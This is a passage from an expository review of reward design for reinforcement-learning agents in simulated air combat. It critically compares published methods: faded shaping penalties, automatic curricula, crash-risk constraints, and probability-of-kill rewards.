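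The outcome reward has four values: a reward for winning, a reward for surviving when the opponent breaks a flight limit, a penalty for losing, and a penalty for every step in which both aircraft survive. Zhu and colleagues call this reward sparse, but the step penalty means it does not depend only on the outcome. The step penalty gives the agent no guidance about where to fly, but it can change which policy is best. With the team's discount factor of 0.996, the discounted penalties for surviving to the limit of 2,000 steps add up to about 250 times the step penalty. If the penalty for losing is smaller than that, an agent that cannot win does best by losing quickly. The paper doesn't give the four values, so readers cannot check whether it was smaller.

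The agent also pays the handcrafted penalty at every step. It is

A, when the distance d is more than 3,000 metres, and

A + k · [(d/1,600 − 1)² + 1], when d is 3,000 metres or less.

A is a weighted sum of the squares of the track angle and the adverse angle, each split into two components. It is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it. The number k sets the weight of the distance part.

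The distance penalty is zero while an agent is out of range, but within 3,000 metres it applies at every step. It is about 1.8k at the edge of that range and still k at the ideal distance of 1,600 metres. This hardly affects an agent that approaches from behind, because it wins as soon as it comes into range. An agent that meets its opponent head-on has to fly past, turn and get behind it, and it is penalised for as long as it stays within 3,000 metres. The penalty is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

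### Fading out the penalty

The H in HSAC stands for homotopy, the mathematical term for changing one problem continuously into another. At any point in training, the HSAC agent's reward is

outcome reward − q × handcrafted penalty,

where q falls from 1 to 0. The paper uses q in two opposite senses: in its theory q rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty disappears, while in its algorithm q falls. The formula above follows the algorithm.

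Training starts with q = 1, so the agent first learns the same task as the shaped agent. After each update, the program records the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to improve the policy. Once it has 10,000 records, it fits a straight line through them. If the line is nearly flat, learning has levelled off, and the program lowers q by 0.01, clears the records and continues training the same network on the slightly changed reward. After 100 reductions, only the outcome reward is left. Each reduction needs 10,000 new records, so the penalty takes at least a million updates to disappear.

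The idea is that a policy that works well at q = 0.50 should need only a small correction at q = 0.49. The penalty helps the agent find its first wins, and the agent can later unlearn any mistakes the penalty caused.

### What the convergence theorem says

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that fading works. They describe the best policy with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that an optimum normally has to satisfy. The equations change slightly as q changes. According to the theorem, their solutions form a continuous path from the shaped task to the outcome task, and training can follow this path to the end if q changes in small enough steps.

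Even if the theorem holds, the path may not end at the best policy, because local optima also satisfy the equations. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy would do better.

The proof also assumes that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank, which would make the solutions lie on separate curves. The team's networks violate this assumption because they use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't change the policy. Every solution therefore belongs to a continuous family of equivalent networks, and the matrix cannot have full rank. Fading may still work, since all the networks in a family fly identically, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments, not the proof.

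### Results against a target in level flight

In the easier of two tasks, the target flew level and did not react. Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes, and the team then tested it 10,000 times from each of four starting positions. The table shows the win rate, with the average fight length in brackets.

| Start | Outcome agent | Shaped agent | HSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous: agent behind the target | 100% (42 s) | 100% (38 s) | 100% (39 s) |
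| Neutral: each off the other's wing, flying in opposite directions | 100% (40 s) | 3.66% (23 s) | 100% (33 s) |
| Head-on | 73.32% (39 s) | 7.43% (31 s) | 99.94% (25 s) |
| Disadvantageous: target behind the agent | 6.61% (45 s) | 0% (26 s) | 98.38% (36 s) |

From the advantageous start, the agent only has to fly straight until it comes within 3,000 metres of the target, because both angles are already zero and the throttle is always fully open. The shaped agent almost always failed from the other three starts, where it has to turn and get behind the target.

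The lengths of the fights give a clue to the reason. From the disadvantageous start, the shaped agent never won, and its fights lasted only 26 seconds on average. The outcome agent's fights from the same position averaged 45 seconds, so the shaped agent's fights can't all have run out of time. Many must have ended early in a loss, because the agent either broke a flight limit or let the target come up behind it.

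An early loss also ends the penalties. Under the shaped reward, an agent in a bad position is penalized for its angles at every step, and more heavily once it comes into range, so losing quickly may have scored better than a long turn towards a win. A flat bonus for staying behind the opponent has the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues say only that the extra reward biased the agent away from the original task. The explanation based on penalties is a guess without the sizes of the rewards, but it fits the formula and the short fights.

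HSAC began training with the same penalty and still won almost every fight, so the penalty was a useful guide early in training even though it defined the final task poorly. The outcome agent, which never had the penalty, won only 6.61% of its fights from the hardest start.

The experiment doesn't show that the penalty has to fade gradually. To test that, the team would have needed to train another agent with the full penalty and then remove the penalty all at once.

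The percentages are also limited in scope, because each category has a single fixed starting position and the team tested only one trained agent per method. Repeating the fights 10,000 times averages out the randomness in each agent's choices, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the team retrained the agents. All four test positions put the aircraft about 7.1 km apart, whereas the training fights started at 4 to 6 km, so the test partly measures how well each agent handles an unfamiliar starting distance.

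### Results in duels

For the harder task, the team trained new agents by self-play for 10,000 episodes, with both aircraft using the same network. It then ran 100,000 duels for each pairing of agents on the blue and red sides. The paper's win rates exclude draws. The last three columns below convert them to shares of all fights, averaged over both sides.

| Pairing | Win rate without draws, as blue | Win rate without draws, as red | Wins | Draws | Losses |
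|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSAC against outcome agent | 66.8% | 81.3% | 41.9% | 42.7% | 15.4% |
| HSAC against shaped agent | 60.8% | 60.6% | 60.3% | 0.7% | 39.0% |
| Shaped agent against outcome agent | 61.0% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 0.4% | 40.4% |

HSAC's headline win rate of 67.4% is the average of its four win rates excluding draws. With draws included, it won about 51% of its fights against the other two agents, drew 22% and lost 27%. It is still clearly the best of the three, but by a smaller margin than against the level target.

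Zhu and colleagues conclude that the shaped agent's method is unsuited to confrontations such as air combat. Their duels don't support so strong a conclusion, because the shaped agent beat the outcome agent from both sides. With a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, it also did slightly better against HSAC, averaging −0.21 per fight to the outcome agent's −0.27. The outcome agent looks better if survival matters most, since it lost 42% of its fights against HSAC while the shaped agent lost 60%.

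In 100,000 fights against itself, the shaped agent drew only once, whereas HSAC drew about 75,000 times against itself. The team counts this against the shaped agent, as a sign that it had moved away from the original goal. But the original reward penalises both sides for every step, so it favours short fights. When the team scored the self-play fights by the outcome reward alone, the shaped agent had the highest scores, averaging −218 as blue and +112 as red. HSAC averaged about −385 on both sides, and the outcome agent scored below −1,300. These scores show that decisive fights suited the reward the team had chosen, though they do not measure skill against other opponents.

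It is less clear why the outcome agent did better than the shaped agent against a level target but lost to it in duels. One possible reason is that the duelling agents had a fifth as many training episodes, which may have hurt the outcome agent more because it had no guidance towards its first wins. Yet by the team's measure, the shaped agent's learning took the longest to level off, at 8,250 episodes, compared with 6,675 for the outcome agent and 4,455 for HSAC. These figures do not settle the question, because a policy can stop changing while it is still bad.

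Red was easier to fly than blue. When each agent fought itself, red won 69.5% of the decided fights with the shaped agent, 65.1% with the outcome agent and 54.6% with HSAC. The blue aircraft always started with the same heading, while red's position and heading varied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists robustness in non-symmetrical scenarios among the field's persistent problems, and HSAC appears to have handled this problem best.

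Zhu and colleagues treat the nearly equal scores of HSAC's two sides as evidence of a Nash equilibrium. Equal scores cannot establish one, because any policy that fights itself from perfectly symmetrical starts, however bad it is, will score the same on average on both sides. The natural test is to freeze HSAC and train a new opponent to beat it, but the paper does not report doing this.

### How far one handcrafted reward can stand for all

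The study tested only one handcrafted reward, and a rather unusual one. It consists entirely of penalties, and its distance term penalizes the agent for coming into range. PHANG-MAN's low-level policies, by contrast, could also gain points, for example for hits. The shaped agent's failures therefore do not show that handcrafted rewards in general teach agents the wrong behavior. A later study, *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* (2025), also found conflicts between sparse rewards and dense ones, which the agent receives at every step. This makes it less likely that the problem was specific to the Zhejiang simulator.

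Kurniawan and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared reward structures for an actor-critic agent in simulated air combat and found that the choice of reward affected how quickly the agent learned effective tactics. Faster learning is the usual argument for reward shaping, but the most striking result from Zhejiang concerns the agent's final policy. A shaping reward can speed up learning and still make the final policy worse, which is the reason for fading it out.

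Two handcrafted rewards can also lead to very different behaviour. *ACE*, a master's thesis by Greco (2026) at the Politecnico di Milano, compared two in a dogfight between simulated F-16s. The agents used a version of PPO with memory and learned by self-play, without a curriculum or human examples. Both rewards gave the agents detailed feedback at every step, so neither was based only on the outcome.

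In the zero-sum version, each agent gets a score for its angles, its distance, its closing speed and whether it has the opponent in its weapon engagement zone. The rewards depend on the difference between the two scores:

reward of agent 0 = tanh(2 × (score of agent 0 − score of agent 1)),

and agent 1 receives the same number with the opposite sign. The function tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A kill brings an additional bonus for the winner and an equal penalty for the loser. If one aircraft crashes or leaves the permitted heights, it receives −5,000 and its opponent +5,000.

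In the non-zero-sum version, each agent is rewarded for its own flying, so both can gain points at the same time. An agent receives 4 points per step for having the opponent in its zone, 30 for a hit and 250 for destroying the opponent. It loses points for being in the opponent's zone, taking damage and flying dangerously. An agent that crashes loses 5,000 points, and its opponent receives none for the crash.

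Greco trained both versions with full information about the opponent and tested each in ten fights. The two agents trained with the zero-sum reward landed no shots, while the two trained with the non-zero-sum reward landed an average of 6.7 and 2.5 shots per fight. When Greco let the agents observe only their own aircraft, the zero-sum agents again landed no shots, and the non-zero-sum agents averaged 2.5 and 4.0.

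Greco attributes the difference to the unstable learning signal that a purely competitive reward can produce in self-play. The formulas suggest a simpler cause, which is that the zero-sum reward gives agents no direct reward for coming into range. Each aircraft's score includes up to 0.3 points for being at gun range, but the distance is the same for both aircraft, so this term cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. In the non-zero-sum version, the term for a preferred distance of 1,200 metres has the largest weight of the three basic terms.

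The weapon engagement zones differed too. The zone in the zero-sum reward reached 900 metres ahead and 15° to each side of the nose. The zone in the other reward reached 1,500 metres and 30°, giving it about 18 times the volume. An exploring agent would come across the larger zone far more often. The experiment therefore compares two complete reward designs, and its result is weak evidence about zero-sum rewards in general. It is not evidence against a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is also zero-sum but contains none of these terms.

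Greco then trained the non-zero-sum version for longer. One agent improved to 15.0 shots per fight while the other landed only 1.7, even though both had the same reward, aircraft and algorithm. Greco used a single random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a training run, so the thesis cannot show whether another run would have ended with two evenly matched agents.

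## Air Force Engineering University, 2023: learning from win, loss and draw alone

Researchers at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an gave their agent only +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise throughout training, whereas the Zhejiang team used a handcrafted penalty and faded it out. To help the agent learn from these rewards alone, they started early fights from positions where even random flying sometimes led to a hit, then widened the range of starting positions as the agent improved. Zhang described the method, called automatic curriculum reinforcement learning, in a preprint in July 2023. In August, Zhang and three co-authors published a version with more comparisons in the journal *Applied Sciences*.

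Zhang objects that handcrafted rewards take a long time to design, may not be necessary, and can keep an agent from learning if designers choose them badly. Two years earlier, Pope and colleagues had written that reward shaping was necessary for their dogfighting task. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent is far more likely to win by accident in Zhang's simulator than in the one DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials used.

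### A missile that steers itself

Two aircraft start 4 to 16 km apart, flying at 250 to 400 metres per second. The starting angle ranges from −180° to 180°, so the opponent may be ahead, to one side or behind. There are no guns, and in effect each side has one missile.

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A missile comes within 30 metres of its target | Hit: the target loses and the fight ends |
| The target was more than 60° off the aircraft's nose at launch | Miss |
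| The missile has flown for 27 seconds without a hit | Miss |
| Both missiles have missed, or 100 seconds have passed | Draw |

As in the Zhejiang simulator, each aircraft is a single moving point. The agent sets its acceleration, its bank angle and how hard it turns, up to 9 g, and decides when to launch a missile. Its 11 inputs include the direction of its own missile and that missile's distance from the target. The only input about the opponent's missile is whether it is in the air.

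Zhang considers these rules more realistic than those of earlier studies, many of which counted a win as soon as the target entered the missile's attack zone, when the missile may still be thousands of metres away. The Zhejiang agents won in a similar way, by reaching a position with both angles below 60°. In Zhang's simulator, the 60° limit is only a condition for launching, and the missile still has to catch its target. The missile's motor burns for 12 seconds, and then drag slows the missile, so a target that turns away in time can escape.

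A built-in rule called proportional navigation steers the missile, so the agent does not have to. If the direction from a missile to its target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. The rule therefore turns the missile whenever this direction starts to change, and turns it harder when the direction changes faster. Zhang's agent needs to launch from a reasonable distance with the opponent within 60° of its nose, a much wider cone than the 1° PHANG-MAN had to hold to score. Random flying sometimes achieves this, and the automatic curriculum depends on those accidental hits.

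### Three curricula designed by hand

The same group had first tried curricula that people designed in advance. *Maneuver Decision-Making For Autonomous Air Combat Through Curriculum Learning And Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zhang and Huang, 2023) compared three of them with training without a curriculum, using sparse rewards throughout. The angle and distance curricula both made training faster and more stable. The angle curriculum also produced a better agent, but the researchers do not say the distance curriculum did. Training with a hybrid curriculum got stuck at a local optimum.

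The February preprint concluded that the hybrid curriculum harmed training. The journal version, *Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making Through Curriculum Learning and Reinforcement Learning With Sparse Rewards* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports only that the hybrid was no better than the other two curricula. It also gives the intuition behind all three, that closer destinations are easier to reach, and calls the method without a curriculum invalid.

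If the February simulator had the same 60° launch limit, this may explain why the angle curriculum helped most. An agent that starts with its opponent behind it cannot hit anything until it has turned most of the way round, and it gets no reward for turning partway. If it instead starts too far away, it can keep flying and launch later.

The failure of the hybrid curriculum is harder to explain. Judging by its name, it changed angle and distance together, but the automatic method from July does that too. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) may offer a clue. It simulated a much simpler learner that could either find a distant target or settle close to zero, which the paper calls quitting. Whether a curriculum prevented quitting depended partly on when it changed, and nonlinear "adaptive" schedules could beat linear ones. In air combat,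 quitting would mean flying safely to a draw every time. A curriculum that becomes harder before the agent has learned to hit anything could lead it to do this, though the February results do not show whether this happened.

### How random flights set the first range

The automatic method replaces a fixed schedule with one based on results. It first rescales the starting angle, which ranges from −180° to 180°, and the starting distance, which ranges from 4 km to 16 km, so that both run from −1 to 1.

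The program first runs several fights with random starts and untrained agents. It records the starting angle and distance of each fight in which a missile hit. The smallest and largest of these angles become the limits of the first angle range, and the smallest and largest distances become the limits of the first distance range. Training then begins with fights that start within these two ranges only.

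After each round of training, the program tests the agent. If the agent wins more than 20 times and wins more often than it loses, the program widens both ranges by 0.1 at each end. Otherwise the agent trains on the same ranges again. This continues until both ranges run from −1 to 1, which is the original task.

If the accidental hits give a first range of [−0.2, 0.3] for both quantities, the lower end needs eight steps of 0.1 to reach −1, and the upper end needs seven to reach 1. Reaching the full range therefore takes eight widenings, and the upper end stays at 1 during the last one.

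| Widenings | Range | Starting angle | Starting distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.2, 0.3] | −36° to 54° | 8.8 to 11.8 km |
| 1 | [−0.3, 0.4] | −54° to 72° | 8.2 to 12.4 km |
| 4 | [−0.6, 0.7] | −108° to 126° | 6.4 to 14.2 km |
| 7 | [−0.9, 1] | −162° to 180° | 4.6 to 16 km |
| 8 | [−1, 1] | −180° to 180° | 4 to 16 km |

In the first fights of this example, the opponent is always within 60° of the agent's nose, so the agent can launch immediately and only has to learn when a shot is likely to hit. By the fourth widening, many fights require it to turn first. By then it already knows how to finish an attack, and a turn that brings the opponent within 60° of its nose soon leads to a situation from which it has won before.

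Setting the range by the smallest and largest values makes the method sensitive to outliers. A single hit from an angle of −0.9 would stretch the first range almost to its limit on that side, even if every other hit came from near zero. Such a hit becomes more likely as the program runs more random fights, so collecting more data makes the first curriculum harder. A range covering the middle 80% of the hits, for example, would avoid this. Zhang does not report this problem, but also does not say how many random fights were used to set the first range.

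### What the ablation measured

The July preprint tested how much the automatic curriculum contributed by comparing PPO with and without it, a type of experiment called an ablation. The journal version added PPO with a reversed curriculum, from hard to easy, and soft actor-critic with a curriculum. The team ran each method five times, with 40 rounds of training and testing per run. In each test the current agent fought 36 randomly selected past agents. The first two columns of figures below show the averages Zhang reports for the end of training.

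| Method | Wins | Draws | Draws per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, automatic curriculum | 28.5 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
| PPO, reversed curriculum | 21.2 | 80.0 | 3.8 |
| Soft actor-critic, curriculum | 15.4 | 78.9 | 5.1 |
| PPO, no curriculum | 12.0 | 86.7 | 7.2 |

Training with the automatic curriculum produced more than twice as many wins as training without one. This result is based on five runs per method, so it is firmer evidence than the results from Zhu and colleagues, who had one agent per method, or Greco, who used one random seed.

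It is unclear how many test fights these numbers are out of. The wins and draws of the reversed curriculum add up to 101.2, so they can't be percentages or results from 36 fights. If every method had the same number of test fights, there were more than 100, and even the best agents won at most about 28% of them. The threshold of 20 wins for widening the range would then also be low, at less than a fifth of the fights. An agent could move on to harder starts while still drawing most of its fights on the easier ones.

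The automatic curriculum led from the first rounds, but its early lead is not a sign of skill, because each test drew its starting positions from the range the method was using at the time. The agent with the automatic curriculum began with easy tests, while the agent without a curriculum faced the full range from the start. Zhang acknowledges that the number of wins first fell as the starts became harder and later rose as the agent learned. The final figures are comparable only if the automatic curriculum had reached the full range by then, and Zhang does not say when it did.

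The reversed curriculum ends with the easiest starts. If its last tests used those starts, the agent trained on it had an advantage and still won fewer fights, which supports Zhang's claim that the order matters.

The methods are also hard to compare because each fought its own past agents, so one that improved quickly soon faced stronger opponents than one that learned little. Zhang counts more losses as a sign of better training too, because both sides of a self-play fight come from the same method. More decisive fights do suggest that agents on both sides have learned to hit each other, but losing to an older version doesn't show that the current agent is better. Duels between the four methods, like those Zhu and colleagues ran, would have shown directly which method produced better agents.

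Zhang concludes that agents cannot make effective decisions without curriculum learning. The comparison supports this only for 40 rounds of training in this simulator. An agent without a curriculum might catch up if given far more computing power, the approach that a 2026 project on the strategy game Generals.io took.

### Attacking and then turning away

The journal version also describes individual fights, which show what the agent learned more clearly than the averages do. Untrained agents often launch at once, whatever direction they are facing, and both missiles miss. After 15 rounds, the agent sometimes waits before launching, but it still fires at targets outside its 60° cone. In one fight it barely changed direction after launching and was hit. After 30 rounds, it flies much like the final agent.

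The final agent approaches its opponent, gets it inside the cone, launches and then turns away. In one fight against the thirtieth version, the two aircraft began facing away from each other. Both turned to get a shot, the final agent changed direction after launching, and its missile hit. The final agent won two of the three fights shown against the thirtieth version. In the third, both aircraft turned toward each other, fired and turned away, and the thirtieth version's missile hit.

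The reward has no term for approaching, aiming or escaping, so the agent must have learned the whole sequence from the results of its fights. Zhang says it turns away after launching because an aircraft that keeps flying towards its opponent may run into the opponent's missile. The agent learned to do this because a loss scored −1. Other designers reward this defence directly. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes a penalty that applies whenever the agent detects an incoming missile, to push it into defensive manoeuvres.

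The simulator's rules make this tactic easy to find. The missile's guidance formula uses the target's true position and needs no help from the launching aircraft. The agent has only one missile and no gun, so after firing it gains nothing by staying close and can only affect whether it gets hit. In reality, many long-range missiles need updates from the launching aircraft's radar for part of their flight, so a pilot who turns away too early may waste the shot. Zhang's agent never faced that risk. The published fights are also only examples, with no count of how often the agent behaved this way.

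### Where the human knowledge went

Zhang showed that an agent in this simulator can learn a sensible tactic from results alone if its first fights are easy enough. Showing that a handcrafted reward is unnecessary would have required training an agent with one for comparison, and none of the four methods used one. The journal version cites Pope and colleagues for the soft actor-critic baseline but apparently took only their algorithm, not their reward. A fuller test would train PPO agents in this simulator with and without a curriculum, each with and without a handcrafted reward, and then have the four kinds of agent fight each other. The agents with a handcrafted reward might learn faster, or they might pick up bad habits, as the one from Zhejiang did.

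The method also relies on human knowledge of air combat. Zhang chose to vary the starting angle, because an opponent far off the nose is harder to beat, and the distance. Heron Systems based Falco's reward on much the same quantities. The curriculum left out starting speed, although that also varies from fight to fight. People also set the step of 0.1 and the threshold of 20 wins. The guidance law, which engineers developed for real missiles, handles the precise aiming that Lockheed Martin's designers had to teach with a reward for pointing within 1° of the target.

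Putting this knowledge into the curriculum still has an advantage over putting it into the reward, because a handcrafted reward can make a worse policy score higher than a better one. A curriculum only changes which fights the agent practises. Once it covers the full range of starts, every policy's score depends on wins, losses and draws in the full task, however badly the earlier stages were designed. A poor curriculum can still waste time or leave the agent at a local optimum, as the hybrid one did. The advantage also depends on the curriculum finishing. If the range in the worked example had stopped at [−0.6, 0.7], the agent would never have practised against an opponent directly behind it.

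Later researchers have often combined a curriculum with handcrafted rewards. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Learning-based Simulation of UAV Air Combat*, trained drones through courses in attack, defence and then both together, and added a reward based on expert knowledge. The agent in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) first practises pursuit without weapons, then moves to neutral starts with missiles and countermeasures. Its reward combines a sparse term for eliminating the opponent with dense shaping. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat*, adjust the weights of the reward terms because fixed weights can make dense and sparse rewards favour different behaviour. These projects show that designers still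 find handcrafted rewards worthwhile, but they don't refute Zhang's 2023 work, because none of them set out to test whether a curriculum alone would be enough.

### How much a draw is worth

A reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss still involves a judgement about tactics, because it makes turning a loss into a draw worth exactly as much as turning a draw into a win. Air combat does not require the two to be valued equally.

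Suppose an agent can either attack or fly away to a certain draw, and that every attack ends in a win or a loss. If its chance of winning is p, the expected reward for attacking is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If a draw is worth 0, attacking is the better choice only when 2p − 1 is above 0, meaning that a win is more likely than a loss. An agent with a 40% chance of winning has an expected reward of −0.2 if it attacks, so it should fly away. If the designer changes only the reward for a draw, to −0.5, the same agent should attack, because −0.2 is more than −0.5.

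| Reward for a draw | Attacking pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0% |

Real attacks can also end in a draw, for example when both missiles miss. This doesn't change the comparison much, because the agent then gets the same reward as it would for flying away. If a draw is worth 0, attacking has a higher expected reward than flying away when a win is more likely than a loss. If a draw is worth −0.5, a win only has to be more than a third as likely as a loss.

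Football leagues made a similar change when they raised the reward for a win from two points to three and left a draw at one. A team that was level near the end of a match used to need a better than even chance of winning to justify gambling on an all-out attack. Now it needs only a better than one-in-three chance. In air combat, the right value for a draw depends on the mission. A draw may be as bad as a loss if the fighter had to stop a bomber and the bomber gets through, but nearly as good as a win if the fighter only has to get home.

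The reward for a draw could matter a great deal in self-play. An agent that fights an exact copy of itself from fair starts wins half of the fights that don't end in a draw. Under Zhang's reward, those fights average 0, the same as a draw, so the agent has no incentive to prefer either. Zhang's agents drew more than twice as often as they won, although missed shots may account for many of those draws. Zhang did not test any other reward for a draw.

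### Crash risk as a separate limit

Lu and Chen (2025), in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same problem in close combat. Once both agents had learned to evade, their fights often ended in stalemate and they learned little from them. The researchers found that raising the reward for a kill or lowering the penalty for a crash was a brittle solution, because small changes in the balance produced agents that either flew recklessly and crashed or avoided the fight.

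They therefore took crashes out of the reward and set a limit on them. Every fight in which the agent destroys its own aircraft, by flying into the ground or overloading the airframe, has a cost of 1. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a budget b. During training, the program maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b),

where λ acts as the price of a crash. While the agent crashes more often than the budget allows, the program raises λ, and crashing becomes more expensive. Once the risk is below the budget, λ falls, eventually to zero, and the agent can fly more aggressively. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, and the program works out how large a penalty is needed to achieve it.

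The agent builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that trains a network, called a world model, to predict how a situation will develop after each action. The policy can then practise on predicted fights as well as simulated ones. Standard Dreamer did badly, worse than a simpler PPO agent. It tended to overestimate its chances in dangerous situations, which Lu and Chen attribute to poor predictions of rare events such as crashes. They therefore trained their world model to focus on the moments before a fight ends. They also used a discount factor of 0.998 at five decisions per second, so a reward 69 seconds away still counts for half its value. PHANG-MAN's low-level policies had a horizon of about two seconds.

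Lu and Chen tried budgets of 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and no limit. With a budget of 0, the agent became passive, won less and drew often. With budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, it caught up with its rule-based and partly trained opponents within 200 fights, and its exchange rate (kills per loss) was much better than when it trained without a limit. They chose 0.2, which gave the best exchange rate.

This budget still allows an accident in about one fight in five, far too many for a real aircraft. Only accidents count towards the cost as the paper defines it, although one passage describes the budget as a limit on being shot down. How much risk the agent accepts from enemy fire still depends on the reward.

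That reward included much more than the outcome of a fight. In the first stage of training, Lu and Chen used handcrafted rewards taken from Pope and colleagues. In self-play, they kept the rewards for damage and health and switched on each of the others a quarter of the time. The paper's description of the simulator also includes a reward at every step for being close to the opponent and pointing at it. When a fight ends, the aircraft that has collected more of this reward wins. Even the result of a fight therefore depends on a handcrafted formula, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent learns without expert knowledge.

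Lu and Chen defend their choice by saying that self-play agents with only a win-or-loss reward learn slowly and tend to settle on a single style of attack that is easy to counter. They don't report an experiment that isolates this effect. Zhang's tests can't rule out the problem, because every opponent was an earlier version of an agent trained by the same method and might share its weaknesses. A crash limit would also work with a reward of +1, 0 and −1. The designer would still have to decide how much a draw is worth, but would no longer have to use the same three numbers to penalize losing an aircraft.

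## Missile and team combat: outcomes that come late, by chance or through a teammate

Over many fights, a reward based only on wins, losses and draws gives the higher score to the policy with the better results. But an agent learns from individual fights, whose results can be misleading. A well-judged missile shot can fail by chance. The agent can make hundreds of other decisions between launching a missile and hitting the target. In a team, an aircraft can be rewarded for a victory it did nothing to bring about.

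### When a good shot misses

Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory encountered the problem of luck while building computer-controlled opponents for pilot training. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) simulated two learning aircraft against a scripted aircraft that patrols an area. All three resemble F-16s and carry four medium-range missiles each, and the side that scores the first hit wins.

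In Zhang's simulator, a missile that comes within 30 metres of its target always hits. In the Dutch simulator, a missile that reaches its target can still fail. It succeeds with a probability of kill that depends on how far it has flown:

probability of kill = (80 − distance flown in km) / 80.

A shot that flies 20 km therefore works 75% of the time, and one that flies 72 km works 10%. If the agents learn from results alone, they get no reward for one in four of the good 20 km shots and a full reward for one in ten of the bad 72 km shots.

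The agents learn by a method called dynamic scripting, without a neural network. Each has a stock of if-then rules written by people, such as firing at an enemy within 80 km or turning around when a missile approaches. Before each fight, the program draws a set of rules at random, favouring those with higher weights. After the fight, it adjusts the weights of the rules that contributed to the result. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a thesis at Leiden University that repeated the study, gives the formula:

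change in weight = 100 × (reward − 0.5), but never below −25.

A win with a reward of 1 adds 50 to a rule's weight, and a loss with a reward of 0 subtracts 25 instead of 50. Toubman limited the penalty because rules that usually work sometimes lead to a loss, and the full penalty could stop them from being used.

### Rewarding the chance of a hit

The Dutch team compared three reward functions. The binary reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The domain-knowledge reward gives three quarters of its weight to winning, an eighth to time and an eighth to missiles. A winning team gets more for finishing quickly and using few missiles, while a losing team gets more for surviving longer and firing more missiles, since this created chances to win. Wins therefore score between 0.75 and 1, and losses between 0 and 0.25.

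The probability-of-kill reward does not depend on whether a missile works. During training the missiles are harmless, and the fight continues after one reaches its target. The aircraft that fired the first missile to arrive receives a reward equal to that missile's probability of kill. For each later missile, the reward is its probability of kill multiplied by what is left of 1 after subtracting the earlier rewards. In Toubman's example, the first missile has a probability of kill of 0.1, so the reward is 0.1, which leaves 0.9. The second has a probability of 0.8, so the reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

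That 0.72 is also the probability that the first missile fails and the second works. If one team fired both, its total of 0.82 equals its chance of having won the fight with those two shots. The opponent's missiles reduce the reward still available in the same way, so a team that shoots late can earn less.

Judging by the arithmetic, the reward in this method still measures winning but averages out the luck of the last step, although Toubman describes the method as taking winning and losing out of the learning process. Unlike most handcrafted rewards, it does not favour particular angles or distances. It requires a known probability of kill, which a simulator that decides hits by chance already has. Toubman and colleagues rejected the alternative of repeating every fight many times and averaging the results because it would take too much computation.

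### What the Dutch experiments found

The thesis reports these win rates at the end of training:

| Opponent's tactic | Binary reward | Domain-knowledge reward | Probability-of-kill reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Fires only from closer range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evades missiles | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

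Toubman trained the agents 150 times for each combination of reward and tactic, far more than in most air combat studies. The averages have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain an eight-point lead. In the 2015 study, the probability-of-kill reward raised performance by 10% to 19.4%, depending on the tactic and the reward it was compared with.

Agents trained with the probability-of-kill reward fought better by the end of training than those trained with the binary reward, but they did not learn faster. Their improvement levelled off after about 27 fights, compared with 28 for the binary reward, a difference that was not statistically significant.

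The domain-knowledge reward did no better than the binary one, and Toubman blames its two additional terms. They could fail because every loss scores 0.25 or less, and the weight formula turns any such reward into the same change of −25. The agents therefore could not distinguish a narrow defeat from a quick one, although the designers had written half of the reward function for that purpose. After a win, the additional terms could only reduce the increase in weight, from 50 to as little as 25.

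Because of the formula, some of the improvement from the probability-of-kill reward may also come from making the agents more selective about their shots, rather than from removing luck. If a fight depends on one shot with a 40% chance of working, the binary reward changes the weight by an average of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = +5, so the agents become slightly more likely to take such shots. The probability-of-kill reward changes it by 100 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −10, so they become less likely to. The break-even point moves from a 33% chance to a 50% chance. Toubman could have separated the two effects by repeating the comparison without the limit of −25.

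### Why the best training opponent does not win the most

These agents were meant to train pilots, but Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that all three reward functions encourage optimal rather than realistic behaviour. They measured win rates because optimal behaviour is easier to quantify. In the thesis, Toubman suggests that the best opponent may be the one with the most training value for the pilot, just as the best opponent in a video game is the one that entertains the player most.

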